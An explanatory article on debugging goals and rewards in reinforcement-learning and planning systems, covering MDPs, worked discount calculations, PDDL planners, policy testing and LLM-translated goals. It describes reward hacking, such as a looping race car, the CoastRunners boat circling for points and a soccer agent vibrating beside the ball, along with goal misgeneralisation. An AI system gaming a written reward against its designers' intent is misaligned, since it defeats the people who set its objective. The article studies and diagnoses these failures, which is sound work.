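# Debugging goals and rewards in planning and reinforcement-learning systems

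## Rewards, goals and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to increase that score. Automated planning is an older branch of artificial intelligence in which a program uses a description of the world to choose a course of action before it acts. In both, people specify an objective and the program determines how to pursue it. Engineers use such systems to play games, steer robots and vehicles and, more recently, train language models that carry out tasks. Debugging them means finding out whether unwanted behaviour comes from the objective, the program's model of the world or what the program learned in training.

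### The Markov decision process

Researchers describe these tasks with a common model, the Markov decision process (MDP). Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, build it from six parts, which a toy race car can illustrate:

- the states, which are the situations that can arise (the car's position on the track);
- the actions open to the agent (steer one way, steer another, stand still);
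- the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action in the present one;
- the reward function, which assigns a number to each step;
- the starting distribution, which gives the chance of beginning in each state;
- the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

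A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded run of states and actions. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 37% of its value, but when γ is 0.9 it counts for almost nothing.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It specifies either one fixed action or a set of probabilities over actions. The value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards. It equals the reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the state the agent reaches. An agent that acts on Q-values takes the action with the highest one, so it may move to a state with no reward of its own if that state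 leads to later rewards.

Planners and learners reach a policy in different ways. A planner searches a model of the transitions and rewards. It projects the results of possible sequences of actions, adds up the discounted rewards for each, and takes the first action in the best sequence. A model-free learner tries actions, observes the rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards the actions that turned out better than it had estimated. The race car's planner can compare two routes on a map without moving the car, while its learner has to drive both. If the learner never reaches the finish in training, the prize there doesn't affect its policy. Many systems combine the two methods, for instance by searching a few moves ahead and scoring the positions at the end of the search with a learned value function.

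Researchers in planning and control theory usually speak of minimising a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*). Many planners instead take a symbolic goal, a condition that the final state must satisfy.

### A track that rewards going in circles

Suppose that designers want the race car to finish. Crossing the line pays 10 and ends the run, and the direct route takes ten steps. To speed up learning they add a checkpoint on a side loop. The loop takes four steps, pays 1 on the fourth and brings the car back to the start, and the checkpoint never runs out. (Such extra rewards for helpful-looking behaviour are reward shaping; one form, potential-based shaping, avoids the trap that follows.)

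Take a discount of 0.99. The first checkpoint reward arrives on the fourth step, after three rounds of discounting, and each later one is worth 0.99⁴ times the one before. Looping for ever therefore returns

0.99³ + 0.99⁷ + 0.99¹¹ + … = 0.99³ ÷ (1 − 0.99⁴) = 0.9703 ÷ 0.0394 ≈ 24.6.

Driving straight to the finish returns 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.1. An agent that maximises return will circle and never finish.

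With a discount factor of 0.9, the same calculation gives 0.729 ÷ 0.3439 ≈ 2.1 for looping and 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9 for finishing, so the best policy is now to race, even though the reward table hasn't changed. Finishing has the higher return only when the discount factor is between about 0.72 and 0.968. Below that range, the finish reward is discounted so heavily that the nearby checkpoint outweighs it again. With no discounting, the return from looping grows without limit and exceeds any finite reward for finishing.

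The rule that ends a run matters as much, and so does the length of a time step:

| Discount | Setting | Looping | Finishing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Run ends at the finish | 24.6 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | Run ends at the finish | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | Run ends at the finish or after 20 steps | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | Car returns to the start after finishing and the run goes on | 24.6 | 95.5 |
| 0.99 | Run ends at the finish; each step is a quarter as long | 5.8 | 6.8 |

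As a side effect of the 20-step limit, an agent that can observe the step count gets its highest return, about 10.3, by taking two laps of the loop and then crossing the line on step 18.

The written objective given to the system consists of the reward table, the discount, the stopping rule and the time step. Muslimani and colleagues treat the reward function and the discount factor as a pair because which of two trajectories ranks higher depends on both. Published work often omits some of these parts. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving in detail and found that only one thoroughly described all four. They had to write to the researchers for the other nine.

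Knox and colleagues regard driving from one place to another as a task without discounting, since it has a natural end, and note that nearly all the papers discount anyway because deep reinforcement learning works better that way. On that view, the discount is part of the learning method rather than the task. The distinction matters little to someone debugging the finished agent, because the agent was trained with the discount in place. If a discount of 0.99 gives circling a higher return than finishing, training will push the agent towards circling, whatever the designers meant the discount to do.

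### Intended, written and pursued objectives

The race car has three objectives that are easy to confuse. The intended objective is what the designers, or the people the system affects, want it to achieve, which here is finishing the race. The written objective is the reward table with its discount and stopping rule. The pursued objective is the one that best explains and predicts what the finished agent does, including in situations it has not encountered before.

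DeepMind's safety researchers made similar distinctions in 2018. Analytics India Magazine lists their terms as the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, names Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini as the writers of the framework. A claim about which objective a system pursues is stronger than a record of its behaviour, because the claim also has to hold for runs that nobody has seen yet.

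In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal when an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Attributing an objective to an agent in this sense does not imply that the agent represents a goal internally or wants anything. Several goals may also fit the same behaviour. For example, if a car has only ever driven on one track, its rollouts there may be consistent with heading for the finish line, the end of the tarmac and the north-east corner.

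In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) calculate which reward function to attribute to an agent. They rank the candidates by multiplying each one's prior probability by the probability that an agent seeking that reward would produce the recorded trajectory. They run a parallel calculation for "devices", fixed policies that no reward has optimised, and count the behaviour as goal-directed only if the agent hypothesis makes the trajectories more probable than the device hypothesis does. The answer depends on which candidates are included and on the model of how a reward-seeking agent acts. Langosco and colleagues concede that the most faithful such model, which requires retraining an agent on every candidate reward, is intractable.

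### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning a high score on the written objective in a way that defeats the intended one. The looping car is an example. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar, well-known case in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course. In such cases, the agent pursues the written objective, but that objective differs from the intended one. Knox and colleagues therefore dislike the term, because it implies that the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed measure.

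Skalse and colleagues define the idea precisely. Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if switching from one of those policies to another can raise the expected return under one function while lowering it under the other. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it and the owner's reward are not hackable. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on the combined value of what is omitted.

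Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Nearly every written reward is therefore hackable in principle, and they call their definition conservative.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to an ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the written reward earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

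On the track, the two definitions disagree when the discount is 0.9 but agree when it is 0.99. At 0.99, the best policy loops and never finishes, which is worse than any base driver who sometimes finishes, so the reward is hackable under both definitions (given the correlation). At 0.9, the best policy finishes, so the reward is sound under the threshold definition. But a half-trained car that finishes in half its runs and stands still in the rest gets an average return of about 1.9, less than the 2.1 for a car that only loops. Skalse and colleagues would therefore still call the reward hackable. There is some reason to agree, because learners often stop short of the best policy, and this one could settle into the loop during training.

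### Goal misgeneralisation

A learner can also go wrong when the written objective is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *CoinRun* (2023) defines this as an agent behaving everywhere as if it were maximising some other reward R′, which coincides with maximising the true reward R only in the training environments.

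Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can observe its past rewards. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then swapped the expert for a bot that always takes a wrong order. The agent followed this bot skilfully round the obstacles and accumulated negative reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability rather than of goal. This failure lost less reward, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, well above one that follows the wrong bot.

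Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralisation" for agents that could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or could after a little tuning. Langosco and colleagues require only goal-directed behaviour and low reward in that setting. They name two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, which also depends largely on whether the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it is a simpler feature or provides reward more often.

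The stopping rule matters here too. Shah and colleagues also tested agents in a grid world where collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, colliding with a monster gives −1, and shields protect the agent but give no reward. Some agents trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields nearly always useful. In runs of 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The reward was correct throughout, but the short runs rarely included situations in which apples and shields call for different behaviour.

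Checking the score under the written reward is the quickest way to tell the two faults apart. A car that earns more by looping than by finishing keeps a high score even though it isn't doing what the designers wanted, whereas the score of an agent that follows the wrong bot collapses. This check works only if someone keeps computing the reward after training and the reward has a clear meaning in the new situation, which it may not. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually went for the gem. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek yellow objects or lines, which the training reward did not distinguish.

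A hacked reward needs rewriting, whereas misgeneralisation calls for training situations in which the rival goals lead to different behaviour, or for a different learning method. Making an agent more competent in general can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of transitions and a learned model of reward. A better transition model would make the agent less clumsy in new situations, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will also plan better for the wrong goal.

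## Why an objective is harder to debug than a list of instructions

Designers have to find a fault before they can choose between rewriting the reward and changing the training. In an ordinary program, they can usually trace a failure back to its cause. Suppose a programmer steers the toy race car with a list of instructions: accelerate for three steps, turn left at the bend, straighten up for the line. If the car hits the outer wall, a tester can replay the run, see that the car turned one step late and find the instruction responsible. The tester also knows what should have happened, because the programmer wrote that instruction to get the car round the bend.

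A car trained on a reward has no instruction to turn left at the bend. Its reward table gives 10 for crossing the line and has no entry for the bend. An optimiser, the algorithm that searches for a policy with a high return, derived the turn from the reward, the simulator and the runs it happened to collect. If the policy is a neural network, it is a large set of numbers, and a tester can't read any of them as "turn left here". The designers can change the reward, but the behaviour changes only after another round of optimisation, which may also alter what the car does in many other states.

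### The missing expected output

To test a program, a developer runs it on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*, by McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, starts from this definition and explains why it is hard to apply to an MDP. Someone testing a spam filter can compare its output with labels people have given the messages. Nobody has labelled the right action in each state of an MDP, so the tester has to ask whether the simulator and the policy are producing the right data.

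People often use an optimiser because they don't know the best behaviour. McGregor and colleagues ran several hand-written drug schedules through an existing simulation of HIV treatment, and the virus counts spiked higher under the schedule with the most medication. They took this as a sign that the medication carried risks that needed further study. But a mistake in the simulation's equations could have produced the same spikes, and a tester who doesn't know how patients should respond can't tell from the virus counts alone whether the risk is real or the equations are wrong.

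Designers can still check weaker expectations. If they multiply the reward for finishing by a thousand, the car should finish at least as often as before. McGregor and colleagues compare such checks to unit tests, except that a person judges the result by eye. Developers could automate some of them, but only if they know in advance what to expect and can state it in code. A failed check shows that there is a fault somewhere, but a much better policy may exist even when a check passes.

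Chance makes the comparison even harder. As McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues note in *MDPVIS* (2015), bugs are subject to the same random processes as the systems that contain them. Suppose an error sends the race car off the track in one run out of a thousand. A tester who watches a hundred runs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If the programmer then tries a fix, another hundred clean runs are almost no evidence that it worked. A sound policy can also look faulty after a few unlucky runs. Reusing the same seed for the random number generator makes a run repeatable, which helps in studying a known failure, but each seed covers only one sequence of chance events.

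### The soccer agent that vibrated

McGregor and colleagues retell a case that Andrew Ng relayed in his 2003 doctoral thesis. The designers of a soccer-playing agent rewarded it for touching the ball because they assumed that possession goes with scoring goals. The agent stood next to the ball and "vibrated" instead of taking it down the field, because vibrating produced the most touches.

The obvious diagnosis is a bad reward, but McGregor and colleagues show that the same behaviour fits four kinds of fault:

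- **Specification:** the designers asked for the wrong thing, and touching the ball should not earn a reward at all. The evidence for this is strongest if the movement is physically possible, the payments match the design and vibrating still earns more than scoring.
- **Implementation:** the simulator's code is wrong, and the agent should not be able to vibrate beside the ball. A tester could compare the movement with what a real player or robot can do.
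- **Integration:** the parts work separately but combine badly, so that the simulator grants the touch reward far too often. A tester could compare the number of payments with the number of separate kicks that a spectator would count.
- **Optimisation:** advancing and scoring would earn more, but the optimiser did not discover how to do it. A tester could steer the agent through a scoring run and calculate its return.

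To see how these faults interact, suppose the reward is 0.1 for touching the ball and 10 for scoring a goal, play ends at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99. The vibrating agent touches the ball on every step forever. The scoring agent touches it on every fifth step, starting with the first, and scores on step 50.

| Version of the system | Return from vibrating | Return from scoring |
|---|---|---|
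| As described | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| A goal pays 20 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| The body can touch the ball only on every fifth step | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| A touch pays at most once in ten steps | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| A touch pays nothing | 0 | 6.1 |

If the system is as described, an optimiser that settles on vibrating has made the better of the two choices. If reaching the goal gave a reward of 20, the same behaviour would mean that the optimiser had missed a better policy. To tell these cases apart, Knox and colleagues recommend comparing the return of the undesirable run with the return of the same run, changed as little as possible to remove the undesirable part. If the undesirable run has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. The comparison doesn't show whether the loophole comes from the reward, the simulator or the way they fit together.

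A successful repair does not show which mistake the designers made either. Slowing the body down, limiting how often the touch reward is given, and removing that reward each make scoring the better policy, so any of them could stop the vibration whatever the mistake was. A repair may also leave a fault that only appears under new conditions. Suppose the designers limit the touch reward to once in ten steps, and the agent later meets defenders who stop nine attacks in ten and take the ball. An attack then returns about 1.02 on average and vibrating about 1.05, so vibrating is slightly better again.

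### High and low scores

The score does not reliably show which fault is present, and a high score may itself be a sign of a fault. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) first described the boat-racing agent that became a standard example of reward hacking. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly and knocked over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

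Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. A score calculated from the written objective has the same mistakes as the objective, so it can't reveal them. A separate count of finished races would have revealed the problem in this case.

DeepMind and OpenAI also diagnose the boat's behavior differently. DeepMind (2020) presents the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. OpenAI says the points came with the game and the researchers adopted them as a stand-in for winning. The two accounts suggest different repairs. If the points were added to a sound reward, the designers could simply delete them, but in the game as OpenAI describes it, deleting them would leave the agent with no direct reward for getting round the course.

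A low score is just as ambiguous. McGregor and colleagues list three possible causes unrelated to the reward: an unlucky set of runs, a bad starting policy or a bug in the optimiser. Repeating the training with new random draws helps to check for bad luck. Starting again from a very different policy helps to check for a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different one would do better. The tester can also change the reward so drastically that the best policy must change too. If the learned policy stays the same, there is probably a bug.

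Knox and colleagues describe a case in which the problem is the learner's skill, not the reward. A self-driving car that receives a heavy penalty for collisions may learn to stay parked. Suppose arriving scores 10, crashing scores −100 and parking scores 0. A beginner that crashes in half its runs averages −45, so at its present skill it does better to stay parked. A driver that crashes in one run out of a hundred averages 8.9. The reward ranks these three policies sensibly, but the car is stuck because it has no safe way to become a better driver. Permanently reducing the penalty to get the car moving would damage a sound objective to compensate for a weak learner. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or temporarily reducing the weight on collisions and restoring it as the driving improves.

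Published results don't always contain enough information to make this distinction. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaped rewards, and only three of those eight reported the return of the learned policies. The rest measured performance in other ways, so when their cars collided often, a reader could not tell how much of the problem came from the optimiser failing to maximise the reward and how much came from the reward favouring driving that led to collisions.

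### Why optimisers exploit rare errors

A bug that almost never occurs does little harm in ordinary testing, but it can determine an optimiser's whole policy. McGregor and colleagues explain that an optimiser tries many policies during its search, and some of them push the simulator into extreme states that its programmers never checked. They add that an unlikely event can carry enough reward to affect which policy comes out best.

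On the race track without its checkpoint, driving straight to the finish returns 9.1 at a discount of 0.99. Suppose a bug in the collision code gives each bump against the barrier beside the start a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of 100. A test driver who bumps the barrier once per run would need about 700 runs to have an even chance of seeing the bug. A car that bumps it on every step forever averages 0.1 per step, so its discounted total is 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10, which is more than it would get by driving to the finish.

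A test driver encounters the bug only as often as normal driving triggers it. A learner starts out in much the same way, but once a bump has earned reward, training makes the policy bump more often, so the bug occurs more and more. Designers may then see a strange policy whose cause they could hardly have found by driving the car themselves. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues advise testers to look closely at the most extreme rollouts.

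Errors that take reward away have the opposite effect. If the simulator wrongly penalises a legal short cut, the agent learns to avoid it, and recordings of the finished policy won't show the bug. The only sign is a return somewhat lower than the car could have achieved, which nobody will notice unless they know the best possible return.

### Errors that only slow learning

A learner can adapt to mistakes in its own code so well that the programmer doesn't notice them. Many learners keep an estimate of each Q-value and, after every attempt, move it a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. Suppose the programmer meant to set this fraction to 0.1 but typed 0.01. If every attempt gives the same result, both versions eventually reach the same estimate, and neither reports an error. After 50 updates, however, the correct version has closed 99% of the gap between its first estimate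 and that result, while the faulty one has closed only 39%. The programmer could easily conclude that the task is difficult or the reward uninformative. A designer who tunes rewards by what Booth, Knox and colleagues call an ad hoc process of trial and error may then change the objective to compensate for the typing error.

Other silent errors change the task itself. McGregor and colleagues found one in RLPy, a library of practice problems for reinforcement learning. In its Mountain Car problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to escape. A "noise" setting controls the chance that a random action replaces the one the agent chose. The programmers had capitalised the setting's name inconsistently, so the simulator ignored the value a user selected. When McGregor and colleagues set the noise to 0.2 and plotted the car's position over many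 runs, the runs showed no variation, although they should have differed. The developers' own displays did not show whether runs varied, so the developers would not have noticed the mistake. An agent trained on this version would have learned to drive without noise, and its score would have measured performance on a different task from the one the user had set.

The library's maintainers accepted the correction within a day. The cause was easy to find once someone had noticed the symptom, but each run looked normal by itself, so noticing it required an expectation about the whole set of runs. A symptom can also appear some distance from the error. McGregor and colleagues, working on wildfire policy, suspected a division by zero in the optimiser when they found they could improve its policies by hand.

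Exact algorithms can solve an MDP with few enough states, which gives the tester an expected output. On the track without a checkpoint, a learner's estimate for the start should approach 9.1, and it should take roughly the same number of updates after each code change. This test would catch the misplaced decimal point, but it would probably miss an error that arises only in the extreme states of a larger simulator.

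### The case for stating outcomes

Despite these difficulties, the standard textbooks favour objectives that describe results. Knox and colleagues quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's general rule that designers should base a performance measure on what they want achieved in the environment rather than on how they think the agent should behave. They report that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give almost the same advice in their reinforcement-learning textbook. Sutton and Barto add that designers who know something about effective behaviour should build that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value function.

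The main reason for this advice is that an instruction covers only the situations its author had in mind. "Stay in your lane" is a good rule until a pedestrian beside the lane starts to behave unpredictably. An objective that rewards safe arrival still applies then, although nobody listed the case in advance. Knox and colleagues point out that one driving paper's penalty for lane changes would discourage a car from moving away from such a pedestrian. Another paper rewarded a racing car for staying near the centre of the track, and acknowledged that this kept its cars from taking the best line.

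The soccer agent and the boat partly support the textbooks' advice, since both were rewarded for a means (touching the ball, hitting targets) and not for the result. But Booth and colleagues note that a reward matching the true aim is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and that agents can find it hard to learn from. OpenAI adds that capturing exactly what people want is often difficult or infeasible. Designers therefore return to easily measured substitutes, even when they accept the advice.

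One remedy OpenAI proposed for the boat was to train the agent to imitate people, which again gives the tester something like an expected output. Most human players try to finish the race, so an agent that copied them would try to finish too. Demonstrations help less in situations the human players never reached, because there the tester still has nothing to compare the behaviour with.

The difference from ordinary software is one of degree. Conventional programs also fail at random and combine badly with one another, and the reward function, the simulator and the optimiser are themselves programs that people can test line by line. The Mountain Car fault, for example, was caused by a capital letter. Still, a policy's behaviour and score are not enough to identify which of these parts needs repair. A tester has to change one part while holding the others fixed, and often has to run the optimiser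 again after each change. It is much less certain how often each kind of fault occurs in practice, because the soccer agent and the boat are single cases and McGregor and colleagues describe the evidence from their own case study as anecdotal. Debugging is easier when a planner can prove that its plan is the best one for the model and goal it received, because a tester can then largely set the optimiser aside and examine the model and the goal.

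## Checking goals in automated planners

An optimal symbolic planner returns the shortest or lowest-cost plan that its model and goal allow. Planners usually read both in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes PDDL as a pair of files, a domain file that lists the available actions and a problem file that gives the starting state and the goal.

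A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. Taking action *a* in state *s* produces the state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). The goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state, whatever else is true in it.

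### A delivery that leaves the van behind

Suppose a depot manager wants a van to take a parcel to a house and come back. The domain file has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | van at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in van | parcel at depot |
| Drive out | van at depot | van at house | van at depot |
| Unload | van at house, parcel in van | parcel at house | parcel in van |
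| Drive back | van at house | van at depot | van at house |

A van and a parcel start at the depot. The manager writes the goal as `(at parcel house)`, and the planner returns a three-step plan: load, drive out, unload. No shorter plan reaches the goal, but this one leaves the van at the customer's house. If the manager adds `(at van depot)` to the goal, the shortest plan has a fourth step, drive back.

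The manager could also make the opposite mistake and list everything that should happen along the way, including "parcel in van". Unloading deletes that fact when it adds "parcel at house". No reachable state contains both, so the planner finds no plan.

### Checks on the plan and on the goal

The most basic check is plan validation, for which researchers commonly use a program called VAL. A validator starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and tests whether the final state satisfies the goal. If a plan unloaded the parcel before driving out, the validator would stop at the unloading step and report that "van at house" was false. It accepts the plan that abandons the van, because it reads the goal from the same problem file as the planner and doesn't check whether that goal is right.

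When a planner finds no plan, a tester can look for the cause by removing goal conditions one at a time until a plan appears. If the goal includes both "parcel in van" and "parcel at house", removing either one makes the problem solvable, so the two conflict. If each condition is unreachable by itself, the fault is more likely to be in the starting state or the actions. This check only finds goal conditions that are impossible or incompatible. It would never catch the manager's first mistake, leaving out a condition, because that makes a goal easier to reach.

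A user who dislikes a valid plan can ask why the planner did not choose another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns such questions into extra constraints on the planning problem. If the manager asks why the van didn't drive back, the planner solves the problem again with "drive back" as a compulsory step. The new plan has four steps and also satisfies the written goal. The manager can see that returning was possible and that the planner left it out because it adds a step the goal doesn't require. A manager can discover this way that the goal is missing a condition for the van's return, but only if they already have that return in mind.

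Sometimes a plan seems strange to the user because their model of the world differs from the planner's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes explaining the plan by correcting the user's model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines such an explanation as an update to the user's model that makes the planner's optimal plan optimal in that model too. Suppose the van takes the ring road although the bridge is shorter. If the planner's model lists the bridge as closed and the manager believes it is open, the explanation is that the bridge is closed. If the manager knows that the bridge reopened yesterday, this explanation reveals an error in the domain file.

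Model reconciliation can also test the goal if the comparison includes it. The manager's model would contain the condition "van at depot", which is missing from the planner's. The smallest update that makes the three-step plan optimal is to delete that condition from the manager's model. This identifies the fault exactly but presents it as the manager's misunderstanding, so a person still has to decide to change the planner's goal instead.

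The method also needs an estimate of what the user believes. Even with a good estimate, several updates may tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value them differently although they are equivalent in theory.

### Testing learned action policies

The checks so far examine one plan from one starting state. Some researchers instead train a neural network on planning problems to act as a policy, which chooses an action in any state without searching. This is faster, but there is no longer a proof that the plan is optimal. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) describes how to test such policies automatically. Earlier tests looked for states where a policy fails, but some failures are unavoidable. If the van starts with an empty tank and there is no fuel, no policy can deliver the parcel.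 The paper therefore calls a state a bug only if some other policy would do better from there.

People train these policies mainly for problems where planning is too slow, so finding the best possible plan is not a practical way to confirm a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues instead use test oracles, which are faster checks that confirm some bugs but miss others. One oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from a state and then lets the policy continue. If any of these runs reaches the goal at a lower cost than the policy's own run, the state is a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues also prove that optimistic estimates of the remaining cost cannot confirm a bug, so the tester has to find a better plan.

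The test states come from random walks of up to five steps, which the researchers can steer towards states where the policy's route is long. They used only problems that the policy solved from the normal starting state. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, the policy failed to reach an attainable goal from 8.5% of the states reached by unsteered walks and 64.4% of those reached by steered walks. Because steering is meant to find bad states, the second figure does not estimate how often the policy would fail in use. But both figures show that success from the usual start is weak evidence about states a few steps away. The tests took hours, partly because the networks were slow to run.

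Later work improves the search and the oracles. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) steers the walks towards states from which the policy nearly loops or takes a detour. On a problem modelled on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus, steering by detours raised the share of test states confirmed as bugs from 36% to 52%, but no single method was best on every problem.

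*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* compares pairs of states in which one is easier than the other, and counts the easier state as a bug if the policy does worse from it. *Gimitest* (2026) applies the same idea to a policy that balances a pole on a cart. It found over 100 cases in which the policy succeeded when the pole started tilted but failed when it started closer to upright.

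A bug state may come long before the mistake. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) point out that if a car accelerates towards a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug. They define a fault as a decision that takes the system from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where none can. Their program finds faults by working backwards along an unsafe run. The most effective version found at least one fault in 86% of test cases, and there was nearly always only one.

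Whether these methods also test the goal depends on the standard the tester chooses. A policy that abandons the van has no bug when judged by the manager's written goal. Steinmetz and colleagues allow the testing objective to differ from the training objective, and Jain and colleagues do this by testing only the safety of policies that learned to reach goals. A separate test that the van ends at the depot would reveal the omission, but someone would have to think of writing it.

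### Goals that language models write

People who don't know PDDL can describe a task in ordinary language and have a language model translate the description into PDDL. Zuo and colleagues built the Planetarium benchmark to measure how often the translation is right. It has 145,918 descriptions, each paired with a correct problem file, drawn from three standard planning domains.

Comparing two files word by word would reject many good translations, because different goals can describe the same task. For example, if a tower uses all three blocks in a problem, the lowest must be on the table, whether or not the goal lists that fact. The benchmark's algorithm first adds to each goal the facts that must be true in every reachable goal state. It then represents each problem's objects and facts as a graph and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure.

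Of the files GPT-4o wrote without examples, 96.1% could be parsed, 94.4% were solvable and 24.8% were correct. So for roughly 70% of the descriptions, a planner could produce a valid plan for the wrong problem. Not all of these errors are goal errors, because a correct file must have the right starting state as well as the right goal.

*SPAR* (2025), which uses language models to write domain files for aerial robots, likewise treats solvability as only a first test, because solvability shows just that some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports correctness of 24.8% to 34.2% on Planetarium. It also notes that translations are difficult to verify automatically outside benchmarks, because doing so requires a formal description that is already correct, and a new domain has none.

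*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports much higher figures. The researchers, who work at the company Filuta AI, asked six models to translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The models had to produce only goals, for a specific application, so these results do not show that models have solved the Planetarium task. Balyo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to ambiguous language and to limits in how the domain was represented. Even at 96%, one goal in 25 is wrong, and a wrong goal may still parse and produce a valid plan.

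### Are goals easier to write than rewards?

Many researchers assume that people find goals easier to specify than rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards*, mostly on people who had never taken an AI course. In the tasks, a robot carried a suitcase, an arm stacked blocks and a self-driving car collected a passenger. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, and none involved chance.

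In the main specification study, 15 people watched videos of the desired behaviour and wrote objectives that would produce it. For a goal, they selected the facts to achieve. For a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking each action while a given fact was true. Everyone used both methods. Another 15 people saw finished goals and rewards and chose which of three videos matched each one. Two smaller follow-ups changed the specification task.

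| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying, main study (15 people, 3 tasks each) | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Specifying, with videos that mark facts becoming false (5 people, 3 tasks each) | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Specifying, with points for facts alone (15 people, 1 task each) | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Predicting behaviour (15 people, 3 tasks each) | 42 of 45 | 41 of 45 |

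Rani and colleagues conclude that people's ability with the two methods is comparable, although rewards did better in the main study. The most common error with goals was to include a fact that was true only temporarily, such as the robot holding the suitcase when it puts the suitcase down at the end. This is the "parcel in van" mistake, and it makes the goal unachievable. The gap disappeared in a follow-up where the videos marked which facts became false, but that follow-up had only five participants. The scoring also slightly favoured rewards. A reward counted as correct even if it allowed behaviour other than that shown in the video, as four of the 21 did, whereas a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong.

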